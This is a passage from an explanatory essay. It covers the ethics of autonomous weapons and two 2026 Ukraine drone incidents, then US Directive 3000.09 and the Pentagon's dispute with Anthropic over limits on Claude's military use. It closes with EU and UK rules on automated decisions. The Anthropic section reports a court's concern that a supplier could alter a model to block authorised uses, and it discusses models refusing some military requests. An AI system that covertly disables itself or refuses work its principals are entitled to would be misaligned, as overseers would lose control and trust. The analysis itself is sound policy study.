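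The qualification "in one respect" matters because other considerations can matter more. A government choosing between a careful racist and a well-meaning soldier with terrible aim might reasonably send the racist. The argument also relies on a comparison between the machine and a good soldier, but an army has to compare the machine with the soldiers it actually has. The argument gives governments a reason to prefer human soldiers, but it does not support a ban in all circumstances without a further premise about how much motives weigh against lives.

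### The lives a ban could cost

Opponents of the ban point to how badly people behave in war. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot can hold its fire until the target is certain, because it does not have to protect itself. It has no desire for revenge, and it does not ignore new evidence that conflicts with a first impression. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted to mistreating one.

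Arkin expected the machines to have flaws and proposed using them beside soldiers in narrow situations. Arkin later supported a moratorium until researchers had established how well the machines perform, but objects to a permanent ban. If an army is going to fight anyway, and a machine would wrongly kill fewer people than any other method on the same mission, forbidding the machine means more innocent people die. Supporters of the ban have to be able to explain to those people's families why it was worth it.

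Existing law supports this argument more than its opponents usually admit. The duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon, and the ICRC argues that it may sometimes require an army to choose a human-controlled weapon over an autonomous one. The same reasoning would support choosing the autonomous weapon if it harmed fewer civilians. In that case, a ban "in all circumstances" would force a commander to use the more harmful method.

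The ICRC replies in an advocacy paper that promoters of new weapons often promise precision, but that the most technologically sophisticated recent conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This is a good reason to distrust the promises, but it is weaker evidence that the weapons are imprecise, because an army can cause devastation with precise weapons by using a great many of them or choosing its targets badly.

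Arkin's argument also depends on which alternatives to full autonomy are considered. An army could let a machine veto a soldier's shot without letting it fire by itself. If this combination made fewer mistakes than either the soldier or the machine alone, the ban would save lives compared with full autonomy. Supporters of autonomous weapons would then need a situation in which no person can take part, such as when electronic jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator. Jamming is probably why the issue became urgent in Ukraine.

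### Four in a hundred or seven in a hundred

Suppose an army has to retake a town using either autonomous drones or soldiers, and would strike 100 people either way. The drones would wrongly hit 4 people who are civilians, wounded or surrendering, while the soldiers would wrongly hit 7. Then suppose a second case in which the drones would wrongly hit 7 such people and the soldiers 4.

| View | Machine 4, soldiers 7 | Machine 7, soldiers 4 |
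|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (Arkin) | Use the machine | Use soldiers |
| Responsibility (Sparrow) | Use soldiers, unless someone can fairly answer for the machine's 4 | Use soldiers |
| Dignity (Asaro, Heyns) | Use soldiers | Use soldiers |
| Right reasons (Purves and colleagues) | A reason against the machine, which 3 lives may outweigh | Use soldiers |
| The ICRC's clause | Machine forbidden | Machine forbidden |

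Everyone agrees in the reversed case, so it does not test whether an intrinsic reason exists. The views differ in the first case, where a believer in dignity has to accept 3 more wrongful victims for every 100 strikes. In return, a person decides to strike each of the other people the army hits, most of whom are lawful targets. Asaro's objection applies to all 100 strikes, not only the mistakes, so it would still apply if the error rate fell.

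The first case favours the machine less if using it changes how the army fights. Drones are cheap and put no soldiers at risk, so the army might carry out 200 strikes instead of 100. At the same error rate, it would wrongly hit 8 people, one more than the soldiers would have. The average error rate can also hide the risk of many mistakes at once. Soldiers tend to make separate mistakes, but every copy of a program has the same flaw, so a fleet of drones could have an excellent record for months and then attack a column of refugees in an afternoon. An outcome criterion can account for both effects if someone measures total harm and not just errors per strike.

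A person could also hold an intrinsic view with a limit. They might accept 3 extra wrongful victims per 100 strikes to keep the decisions in human hands, but not 30. This position is coherent, and many people probably hold something like it, but it does not support an absolute ban.

### Artillery and mines

Armies have long killed people without making a decision about each one. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't know who is in it, and nobody knows who will step on a mine. If respecting people requires a human to decide on each killing individually, then using artillery fails that requirement too, though hardly anyone wants to ban it.

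The ICRC's account of the law suggests one answer. The gunner chooses a place and a time, though not individuals, and can judge whether attacking that trench now is lawful. The user of an autonomous weapon often cannot make that judgement, because the machine determines when and where it will strike. This difference is real but one of degree. An officer who releases a drone for five minutes over a trench full of soldiers sets the time and place more narrowly than one who orders an hour-long barrage across a valley. The answer therefore supports limits on time and area, which the ICRC also proposes, better than it supports a ban based on whether the target is a person.

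Another answer is to accept the comparison with mines. The ICRC calls mines "rudimentary autonomous weapons", and most states have banned anti-personnel mines. This precedent makes the proposed clause look less radical, but it does not show that states accepted an intrinsic objection to machines that target people, because they banned mines largely for the harm mines did to civilians.

A defender of dignity can also reply that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, classifies people. It compares a person with a profile and treats a match as sufficient reason to kill, and this may be the real insult to dignity. This reply fits the ICRC's wording best, since the clause refers to profiles that represent people. But a machine would also need to classify people in order to spare a medic. It seems odd to object more to a weapon that kills the soldiers in a trench and spares the medic than to one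 that kills them all.

In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow accepts that the case for autonomous targeting is stronger than many critics had admitted. Sparrow still thinks that killing people with robots fails to respect their humanity, but grants that what counts as respect depends partly on social convention. This makes the objection easier to defend against the artillery comparison, because a convention can treat similar weapons differently, just as a society may find one way of handling the dead respectful and a similar one disgraceful. But because it rests partly on convention, the objection might also fade if people became used to autonomous weapons.

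Opponents' claims about the machine are also in tension. Asaro and Purves and colleagues object to machines deciding whom to kill, but if the machine really does decide, the commander seems less responsible. The ICRC maintains in its legal paper that the machine is only a tool and the human who launches it makes the decision. This makes responsibility clear, but it also makes the weapon seem more like artillery. Although the objection from artillery does not refute the intrinsic view, that view still depends on a distinction that many people feel but few have stated precisely.

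### Two reports from Ukraine

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers about two years earlier, as the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) records. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of a Ukrainian drone company. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones flew to the front near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, cut their communications and searched for targets on their own. The company called this "Terminator mode", and Kokhanovskyy said "Everything it sees will be killed", as quoted in AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

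The drones sent no video of the attack. Piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). Kokhanovskyy's company concluded that its autonomous drones had killed them. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and Kokhanovskyy says the company has not repeated it. A drone maker has a commercial interest in such a story, although admitting to an attack of this kind also carries some risk.

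The evidence for the second case is better. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, the youngest aged 19. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that the drone hit a wall before reaching its target and scattered fragments. According to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026), investigators found an Nvidia computer module in the wreckage with its object-recognition code unencrypted and still readable.

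The investigators work for or with the Ukrainian military, which is a party to the war, but they examined physical wreckage from several attacks. On that basis they believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts think these were the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop.

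The ICRC's proposed ban on machines that target people would have forbidden "Terminator mode", which was set to attack people among other targets, although its only known victims were soldiers whom Ukraine could lawfully attack. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the Russian drone's operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks, so the ban would not have applied, even though the drone killed three civilians.

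The companion limit would have worked better in Zaporizhzhia, since propane tanks at a petrol station are not military by nature. But it might still not have applied. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) reports that the operators had directed the drone towards a specific station, so Russia could argue that humans had chosen the group of targets and that the drone therefore fell outside the GGE's definition. For protecting civilians in cities, the companion limit may be more important than the better-known ban on machines that target people.

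### What the incidents show about error rates

Both reports show that armies can build these weapons from ordinary parts and that the weapons have already been used, so the ICRC is no longer asking states to act in advance. Neither report shows whether machines make more mistakes than people. People chose the propane tanks, and the drone killed bystanders because it failed to clear a building, which also happens to piloted drones, not because it mistook a civilian for a soldier.

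Calculating an error rate requires a count of all strikes, including the successful ones. Nobody has published such a count for autonomous drones in Ukraine, or a comparison with piloted drones on similar missions. The known cases are also a biased sample. Investigators examine the wreckage when a drone comes down in a Ukrainian city and kills people, but they are much less likely to recover one that crashes in a field or hits a Russian position. Manufacturers are more likely to describe their successes than their failures.

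Small numbers make the problem worse. Suppose the drones near Chasiv Yar hit two people and both were lawful targets. A machine that chose wrongly half the time would still produce that result one time in four. Researchers would need roughly 900 strikes by machines and 900 by soldiers, under comparable conditions, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between 4 and 7 wrongful hits per 100 at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would also need to know who each victim was and whether that person was wounded or surrendering.

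Arkin's claim that machines can do better and the ICRC's prediction that they will do worse therefore both remain unproven in combat. Armies could collect some of the evidence by requiring every autonomous weapon to record what its sensors detected and why it fired. But a drone that explodes on impact destroys its recorder, and a drone without a communications link can't transmit its data. According to Small Wars Journal, such attacks may leave no operator logs or video for anyone to check. Someone would have to examine the bodies, often in enemy-held territory.

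## United States rules on autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Armies can rarely count an autonomous weapon's mistakes in battle, but they can test the weapon before they use it. The US Department of Defense has required such tests since 2012 under an internal policy, Directive 3000.09. The policy also requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons in advance, but it does not ban any weapons. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, insisted on a ban when it negotiated with the department, and the dispute went to court.

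### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets by itself, even if an operator can override it. Unlike the definition that states adopted in Geneva, it covers non-lethal force, so it would include the depot's net thrower. It excludes cyber tools and mines.

A *semi-autonomous* weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a specific group of targets but not a whole type, a distinction that the chair in Geneva later drew too. Homing missiles that find their target only after launch count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the missile will detect only the chosen target. An inspector therefore sometimes needs to know how the crew will use a missile in order to classify it.

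Designers of both kinds of weapon must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but a person does not have to approve each shot. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who says that a human must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. On that reading, an officer who checks the depot, sets the camera gun's hours and switches it on may have exercised enough judgement for the whole night.

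The word "appropriate" is defensible, since a crew under missile attack has seconds to decide while a crew hunting tanks may have hours. But the department has never defined it clearly, so the officials who approve a weapon also decide, in effect, what the standard requires of it. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this ambiguity when it revised the 2012 text, and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase was central to the US position at the United Nations.

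Those officials review a weapon twice. Before formal development, it needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before the armed forces field it, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. They have to verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or request instructions. They also check the test plans or results, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and the legal review.

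Much of this concerns outcomes. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission. It explicitly says this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which an army could reach by never firing, but it gives no figure for an acceptable level. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the policy does not prohibit any particular weapon but sets requirements. The camera gun could meet those requirements if it performed well enough, whereas the ICRC's proposed clause would forbid it.

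### Who can skip the review

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior approval but still need testing and legal review. The exemptions limit the machine's authority, what it may attack, and how. "Materiel" means equipment as opposed to people, and "kinetic" force works by physical impact.

| Exempt weapon | Limit on authority | Limit on target or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | An operator selects the targets | None |
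| Defence of a base with personnel or a crewed vehicle | An operator can intervene | Materiel only, against urgent or massed attacks |
| Defence of an uncrewed vehicle or vessel | An operator can intervene | Materiel only |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapon, such as a jammer | None | Materiel only |

The department requires less human involvement to waive the review when a weapon is likely to do less harm. It waives the review for semi-autonomous weapons that can kill people, because an operator chooses the targets, and for jammers that choose their own targets, because they only disrupt equipment. An authority rule that treated all target selection alike would waste reviewers' time by putting a jammer through the same process as a drone that chooses which soldiers to attack.

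Two weapons that have never been through the review show how the exemptions work. One is a gun on a warship that automatically shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches, ready to stop it. The other is a drone that flies over a district for several hours, finds tanks by itself and destroys them.

| Question in the department's flow chart | Ship's gun | Tank-hunting drone |
|---|---|---|
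| Is it already approved, or meant only for semi-autonomous use? | No | No |
| Is it a supervised defence of people's bases or vehicles against materiel? | Yes | No, it goes looking for targets |
| Is it a supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles against materiel? | Not needed | No |
| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel? | Not needed | No, it carries explosives |
| Result | Ordinary approval | Two senior reviews |

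The drone's makers would have to show what it does when an enemy jams its radio. It cannot receive instructions without a link, so if it also cannot keep to the planned time and area, it has to break off the attack. The makers could avoid the review by removing the independent search mode, but not by adding a second mode in which an officer picks one particular formation, because the directive covers weapons that have both modes.

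The ship's gun would lose its exemption if the navy set it to fire at swimmers. A small boat with a crew is harder to classify. The boat is equipment, but sinking it may kill everyone aboard, and the ICRC's proposal has the same difficulty with tank crews. Targeting materiel is only a proxy for low harm to people, and sometimes a bad one. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's highly automated Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. Patriot was used to defend troops and bases against missiles and aircraft, which is close to the purpose that is now exempt.

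Outsiders cannot easily check how the department applies these rules. In 2023 it would not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress has gradually obtained more information. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the department must report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. It must also now tell the defence committees about a waiver within 30 days, with the reason and the expected duration, though they note that it does not have to send an update if the waiver lasts longer than expected.

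### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons.

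The Pentagon rejected both limits on 27 February. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called the decision a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to maintain meaningful safeguards. Department officials had publicly denied any plan to conduct illegal mass surveillance or to remove humans from weapons altogether, but they objected to letting a company write the prohibition. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, worried that the armed forces would come to depend on a model and then be unable to use it in an emergency.

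President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated the company a "supply chain risk". Governments normally worry about supply chains because an enemy might tamper with a product before it arrives, but here the government suspected interference by an American company that had openly stated its terms. The designation went well beyond declining to renew a contract because it restricted defence contractors' use of Claude in their Pentagon work. Liang describes the government's actions as unprecedented.

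Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal bases. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from performing functions the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The panel delayed the effect of its ruling, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

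The fear Katsas described concerns control of the software, since a supplier that can change a model after delivery could in principle disable it during a war, whatever its contract allows. That concern would apply equally to a supplier that set no ethical restrictions but held a grudge, so it does little to show whether Anthropic's two limits were sensible.

### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Under the wording OpenAI published, the department may use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with personal data bought from companies.

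The weapons clause probably forbids much less than Anthropic's limit, although the two look similar. It applies only where another rule already requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate judgement, which can end when an officer launches the weapon. If senior officials approved the tank-hunting drone, the clause might not prevent an OpenAI model from directing it.

OpenAI also said that the contract referred to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not weaken it. This preserves the demanding approval process in the 2023 directive, but the directive did not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI further said that it would supply its models only through the cloud and keep its own safety software running. This assurance is closer to a design criterion, because a drone could not carry the model on board and would lose access to it if its link were jammed.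 A cloud model could still choose targets for drones that stayed connected, unless the safety software blocked it.

That software may itself cause disputes between AI companies and the government. On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders national security agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets the memorandum as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A model that refuses some military requests could be hard to reconcile with the memorandum, depending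 on what the contracts allow.

### Who should set the limit

The government's best argument was about legitimacy, since voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but have no say in who runs Anthropic. If every supplier could attach its own moral conditions, the armed forces might have different rules for their software and their radios, and a commander could discover the difference in the middle of an operation. Another supplier could also easily set conditions that Anthropic's supporters would dislike.

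This argument concerns how authority is divided among humans. It would apply equally if Anthropic had demanded that the Pentagon use *more* autonomous weapons. According to the argument, elected officials should choose what a machine is permitted to decide, but it provides no guidance on what they should choose.

The argument is also weaker when little relevant law exists. "Any lawful use" would be a substantial limit if Congress had legislated on autonomous weapons in detail, but the main rule is a directive that the department writes for itself. The memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days, or by 3 September 2026. No replacement appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest available. In a letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether the department had enough time to analyse the risks. He asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting US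 troops, and warned that the country could lose access to foreign bases because of incidents.

Legislation would address much of this objection. According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft in June that would write the standard of human judgement and the review process into law. The draft would require weapons to have a way for operators to intervene, a manual fallback and records of how they selected targets, and would require the department to keep a database of failures and near misses. The House committee's draft left more to the Pentagon. Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's provisions would become law, and Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear whether those provisions would leave the waiver in place.

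Anthropic had a different kind of reason for the weapons limit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger both troops and civilians. He accepted that such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence, and offered to help the department make the technology more reliable. He based this argument on consequences, not on a person's right not to die by a machine's decision.

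On this view, the limit resembles an engine maker's warning not to run an engine above a certain temperature. Anthropic probably knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, and Shavell thought such knowledge was one of the considerations that should decide who controls a risk. The Pentagon knows more about the battlefield and the alternatives to using Claude. Anthropic's knowledge gives it a strong case for demanding tests and warning its customer, but a weaker case for a veto, because the Pentagon could learn the same facts from those tests and reasonably accept a risk that Anthropic would not.

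It was also unclear what the limit covered. The directive has no category called "fully autonomous", and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. Amodei meant systems that take humans out entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. Read literally, that might include the automatic gun on the ship if nobody were watching it, or exclude the tank-hunting drone because an officer had launched it. Two sides could therefore both accept "no fully autonomous weapons" and still permit quite different machines.

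### When should a reliability limit end?

A limit justified by poor reliability should expire when reliability improves. Keeping it after the machine becomes safer than the alternative causes avoidable deaths, but if it expires too early, people die from the mistakes it was meant to prevent.

The simplest method is to set a date for reconsidering the rules. The White House memorandum requires the department to review its directive every year, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* observes that this puts the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time and ties it to changing technology. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could make any detailed new rules lapse after one or two years, so that Congress has to reconsider them. A set date forces someone to look at the evidence, but technology may improve faster or slower than expected. Officials eager to deploy a weapon may also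 treat the review as a formality.

The alternative is to end the limit when the machine passes a test. Lawmakers would then be using an authority criterion until an outcome criterion took over. They would have to choose an error rate and a comparison, such as the performance of trained soldiers on the same task, and the test would need many trials. If a weapon completes *n* independent trials without a wrongful attack, its true error rate is, at 95 per cent confidence, no more than about 3 divided by *n*. Showing that a weapon wrongly attacks fewer than once in 1,000 engagements therefore takes about 3,000 trials with no errors, or about 4,700 with one.

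The trials also have to resemble war. The directive calls for tests against enemies who adapt, and an enemy who learns that a model mistakes a certain shape for a tank will use that shape deliberately. Three thousand trials without an error against last year's decoys may therefore provide little evidence of how the model will perform against this year's.

Software updates also make the evidence out of date. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms requires a new senior review, which is sensible because a model that recognises tanks better may recognise ambulances worse. Companies release new leading AI models several times a year. If the army replaces the model every four months, it has to repeat most of the trials each time or accept evidence about a different model. A workable rule would let a machine gain authority by passing the tests and withdraw that authority after an update or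 a run of mistakes. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon publicly proposed an error rate at which the weapons limit should end.

### Surveillance without casualties

The limit on surveillance works differently, because someone whose phone records end up in a government database has not been killed or injured and may never find out. A rule that counted only casualties or financial losses would not cover even a system that tracked the whole population.

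The surveillance limit restricts the purposes for which people may use AI, so it isn't an authority criterion in the usual sense either. Anthropic would still object to the surveillance of millions of people if a human official chose each person to watch, approved each search and read each result. Requiring a person to press a button would do almost nothing to satisfy the limit.

Amodei argued that agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Previously, the cost of paying people to read the records gave some protection. On this view, mass surveillance could be legal and still be incompatible with democracy, because legislators wrote the law before such surveillance was cheap. The White House memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", so it does not rule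 out mass surveillance that is lawful and authorised. EPIC, a privacy organisation, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the document professes support for civil liberties but does little to protect them.

As the technology becomes more accurate, the case for restricting autonomous weapons weakens, at least on Anthropic's reasoning, but the case for restricting surveillance grows stronger. A model that confuses people with similar names harms those it misidentifies, but a model that made no mistakes would be far more effective for controlling a population. It would therefore not make sense to lift the surveillance limit once Claude passed a test.

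Lawmakers could try to write an outcome criterion that covers this harm, for example by limiting how many people an agency may track without a warrant. They would have to define tracking, and the threshold would be partly arbitrary. But the number of people tracked relates to the actual objection, which is the scale of the surveillance.

The government's argument from legitimacy is stronger here in one respect, because how far a state may watch its citizens is a basic political question that elected legislators should settle. But it is also weaker, because surveillance can help officials stay in office by exposing their critics and opponents. The people who would normally correct a bad policy may therefore be among those it targets. That gives some reason to value a refusal from outside the government, even from a company nobody elected.

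### The decision to launch nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty and provides for no inspections. The Senate committee's draft would go further in American law by categorically banning the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", as Liang reports. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand sought to ban AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, which the committee's draft would not do.

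These commitments are defined by the kind of decision being made. They would require a human to decide whether to fire a small nuclear weapon at a lone warship, which might kill a few hundred people. Neither the Lima statement nor the Senate's nuclear clause would apply to an autonomous conventional attack on a large dam, even though it might drown a hundred thousand. A test based on the size of the harm would cover the attack on the dam but not the one on the warship.

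The main reason to single out this decision, however, is the size of the harm. If a mistaken launch would kill 100 million people, even a one-in-a-million chance of it each year amounts to 100 expected deaths a year. By the same calculation as before, showing that the chance was below one in a million would take about three million simulated years without a mistake. A computer could perhaps simulate that many years, but the results would all depend on the same assumptions about how a nuclear crisis unfolds, and there has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear powers to check those assumptions against.

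Testing is therefore unlikely ever to justify lifting a reliability-based limit on AI launch decisions, even though in principle it could. Lawmakers can reasonably write the limit as a permanent rule about what AI may decide. The same reasoning would support permanent rules for other decisions where one mistake would be catastrophic and there is almost no experience to learn from, but it gives little support for them where an army could collect thousands of comparable results.

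There is some historical evidence in favour of human judgement, but it is limited. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, prevented a disaster by correctly judging that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. In 1979, however, American operators briefly faced a false attack because someone had loaded a training scenario into a live warning system. There are too few such incidents to calculate an error rate.

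Many people would also think, as a matter of principle, that only a political leader who can be held to account should be able to start a nuclear war, even if a machine would choose more wisely. The Pentagon's argument against Anthropic is similar, but it concerns a company instead of a machine. This principle probably also explains why Biden and Xi could agree so easily. Neither wanted to give up the power to decide, and keeping it did not require either military to give up a weapon, whereas a ban on tank-hunting drones would take away something an army wants to use.

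The line may still protect less than it appears to, because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. A president might have only minutes to respond to a warning. If AI has interpreted the satellite data, estimated the number of missiles and ranked the possible responses, the president could be in much the same position as the guard with the button. The Biden administration addressed this in guidance accompanying its 2024 national security memorandum on AI. The guidance required a human in the loop for actions critical to *informing* the president's decision as well as carrying it out. Trump's June memorandum rescinded both. The president still has to give the order to launch, but the committee's draft, as Liang describes it, would bar AI only from making the final decision.

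## Automated decisions about individuals

A president who orders a launch because an AI has misread satellite data has still formally made the decision. So has a bank clerk who refuses a loan because a computer gave the applicant a low score. European law has dealt with cases like the clerk's for decades. France restricted automated judgements about people in 1978, and the European Union (EU) adopted a similar rule in 1995. The current version, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018 and is probably the best-known authority criterion in civilian law. Decisions about loans, jobs and benefits are also common enough for researchers to study how people behave when they have to approve a machine's recommendations, whereas those who write weapons law mostly have to guess.

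### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The word "solely" makes this an authority criterion, since the article doesn't cover the same refusal if a person genuinely makes it. The reference to effects adds an outcome criterion, which excludes trivial decisions such as which song an app plays next.

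The outcome part depends on how much a decision matters, whether or not it does any harm. A correct refusal of a loan is as significant as a mistaken one, so a bank cannot avoid the rule by proving that its software makes fewer mistakes than its staff. The camera gun's accuracy likewise made no difference under the depot's authority rule.

A company or public body may still automate a significant decision if:

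- it needs the decision in order to enter into or perform a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards; or
- the person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to make an automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. For many loans and online services, the exceptions for contracts and consent make the ban on automated decisions closer to a right of appeal.

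### The credit score that counted as a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), had to decide how far a machine can influence a decision before the decision counts as automated. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA for access to the data it held about her. SCHUFA gave her her credit score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

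The CJEU disagreed, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases". If Article 22 did not cover the score, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it, and banks could not do so because they generally do not know how SCHUFA calculated it. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they never invoke it.

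The ruling makes Article 22 harder to evade, but it also makes it less clear when the article applies. Commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that it was not obvious that a score could be a decision. The same calculation might be a decision at one bank and only information at another, and SCHUFA cannot easily know how each bank uses its scores. The court also set no percentage at which reliance counts as strong.

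In 2018 Europe's data protection authorities warned in joint guidelines that a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. If a bank clerk approves every refusal without opening the file, Article 22 still applies.

An inspector cannot tell whether a clerk reads the files just by counting how many of the software's recommendations the clerk approves. If the software recommends refusing 1,000 loans and is right about 950 of them, a clerk who catches every mistake will still approve 95 per cent of the recommendations, while one who never reads a file will approve all of them. Most real clerks will fall in between, and a bank could also tell its staff to overturn a few refusals at random. The inspector would learn more by planting files in which the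 recommendation is clearly wrong and seeing how many the clerk catches.

### Britain keeps the test and changes the consequence

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* lists alongside the EU text. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This wording covers the problem of the inattentive clerk more directly than the EU's does. The condition about significant effects remains.

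The main change is that the rule no longer generally prohibits the decisions it covers. An employer in Britain may now let software reject job applicants without their consent, provided it has another suitable legal basis for using their data. The employer must tell applicants about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. A prohibition close to the old one still applies to decisions that use sensitive data.

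This is simpler for the employer, and applicants may get answers faster. But the applicant now has to notice that something went wrong and complain, whereas under the EU rule the employer has to make sure an exception covers the decision before making it. Ministers can also specify by regulation which arrangements count as meaningful human involvement, so they could narrow or widen the rule without a new act of Parliament.

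The EU may loosen its own rule, because the European Commission, its executive, has proposed recasting Article 22 of the GDPR as a conditional permission. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among member states later dropped the idea, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member governments had agreed a position on the wider package. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so the existing Article 22 remains the law.

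### The AI Act's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the same decisions differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* reproduces the Act's list of AI uses in eight areas. These uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, filtering job applications, grading students, examining asylum claims and deciding who receives public benefits. They remain legal, but the Act classifies the systems as "high-risk", and their makers must meet requirements such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight.

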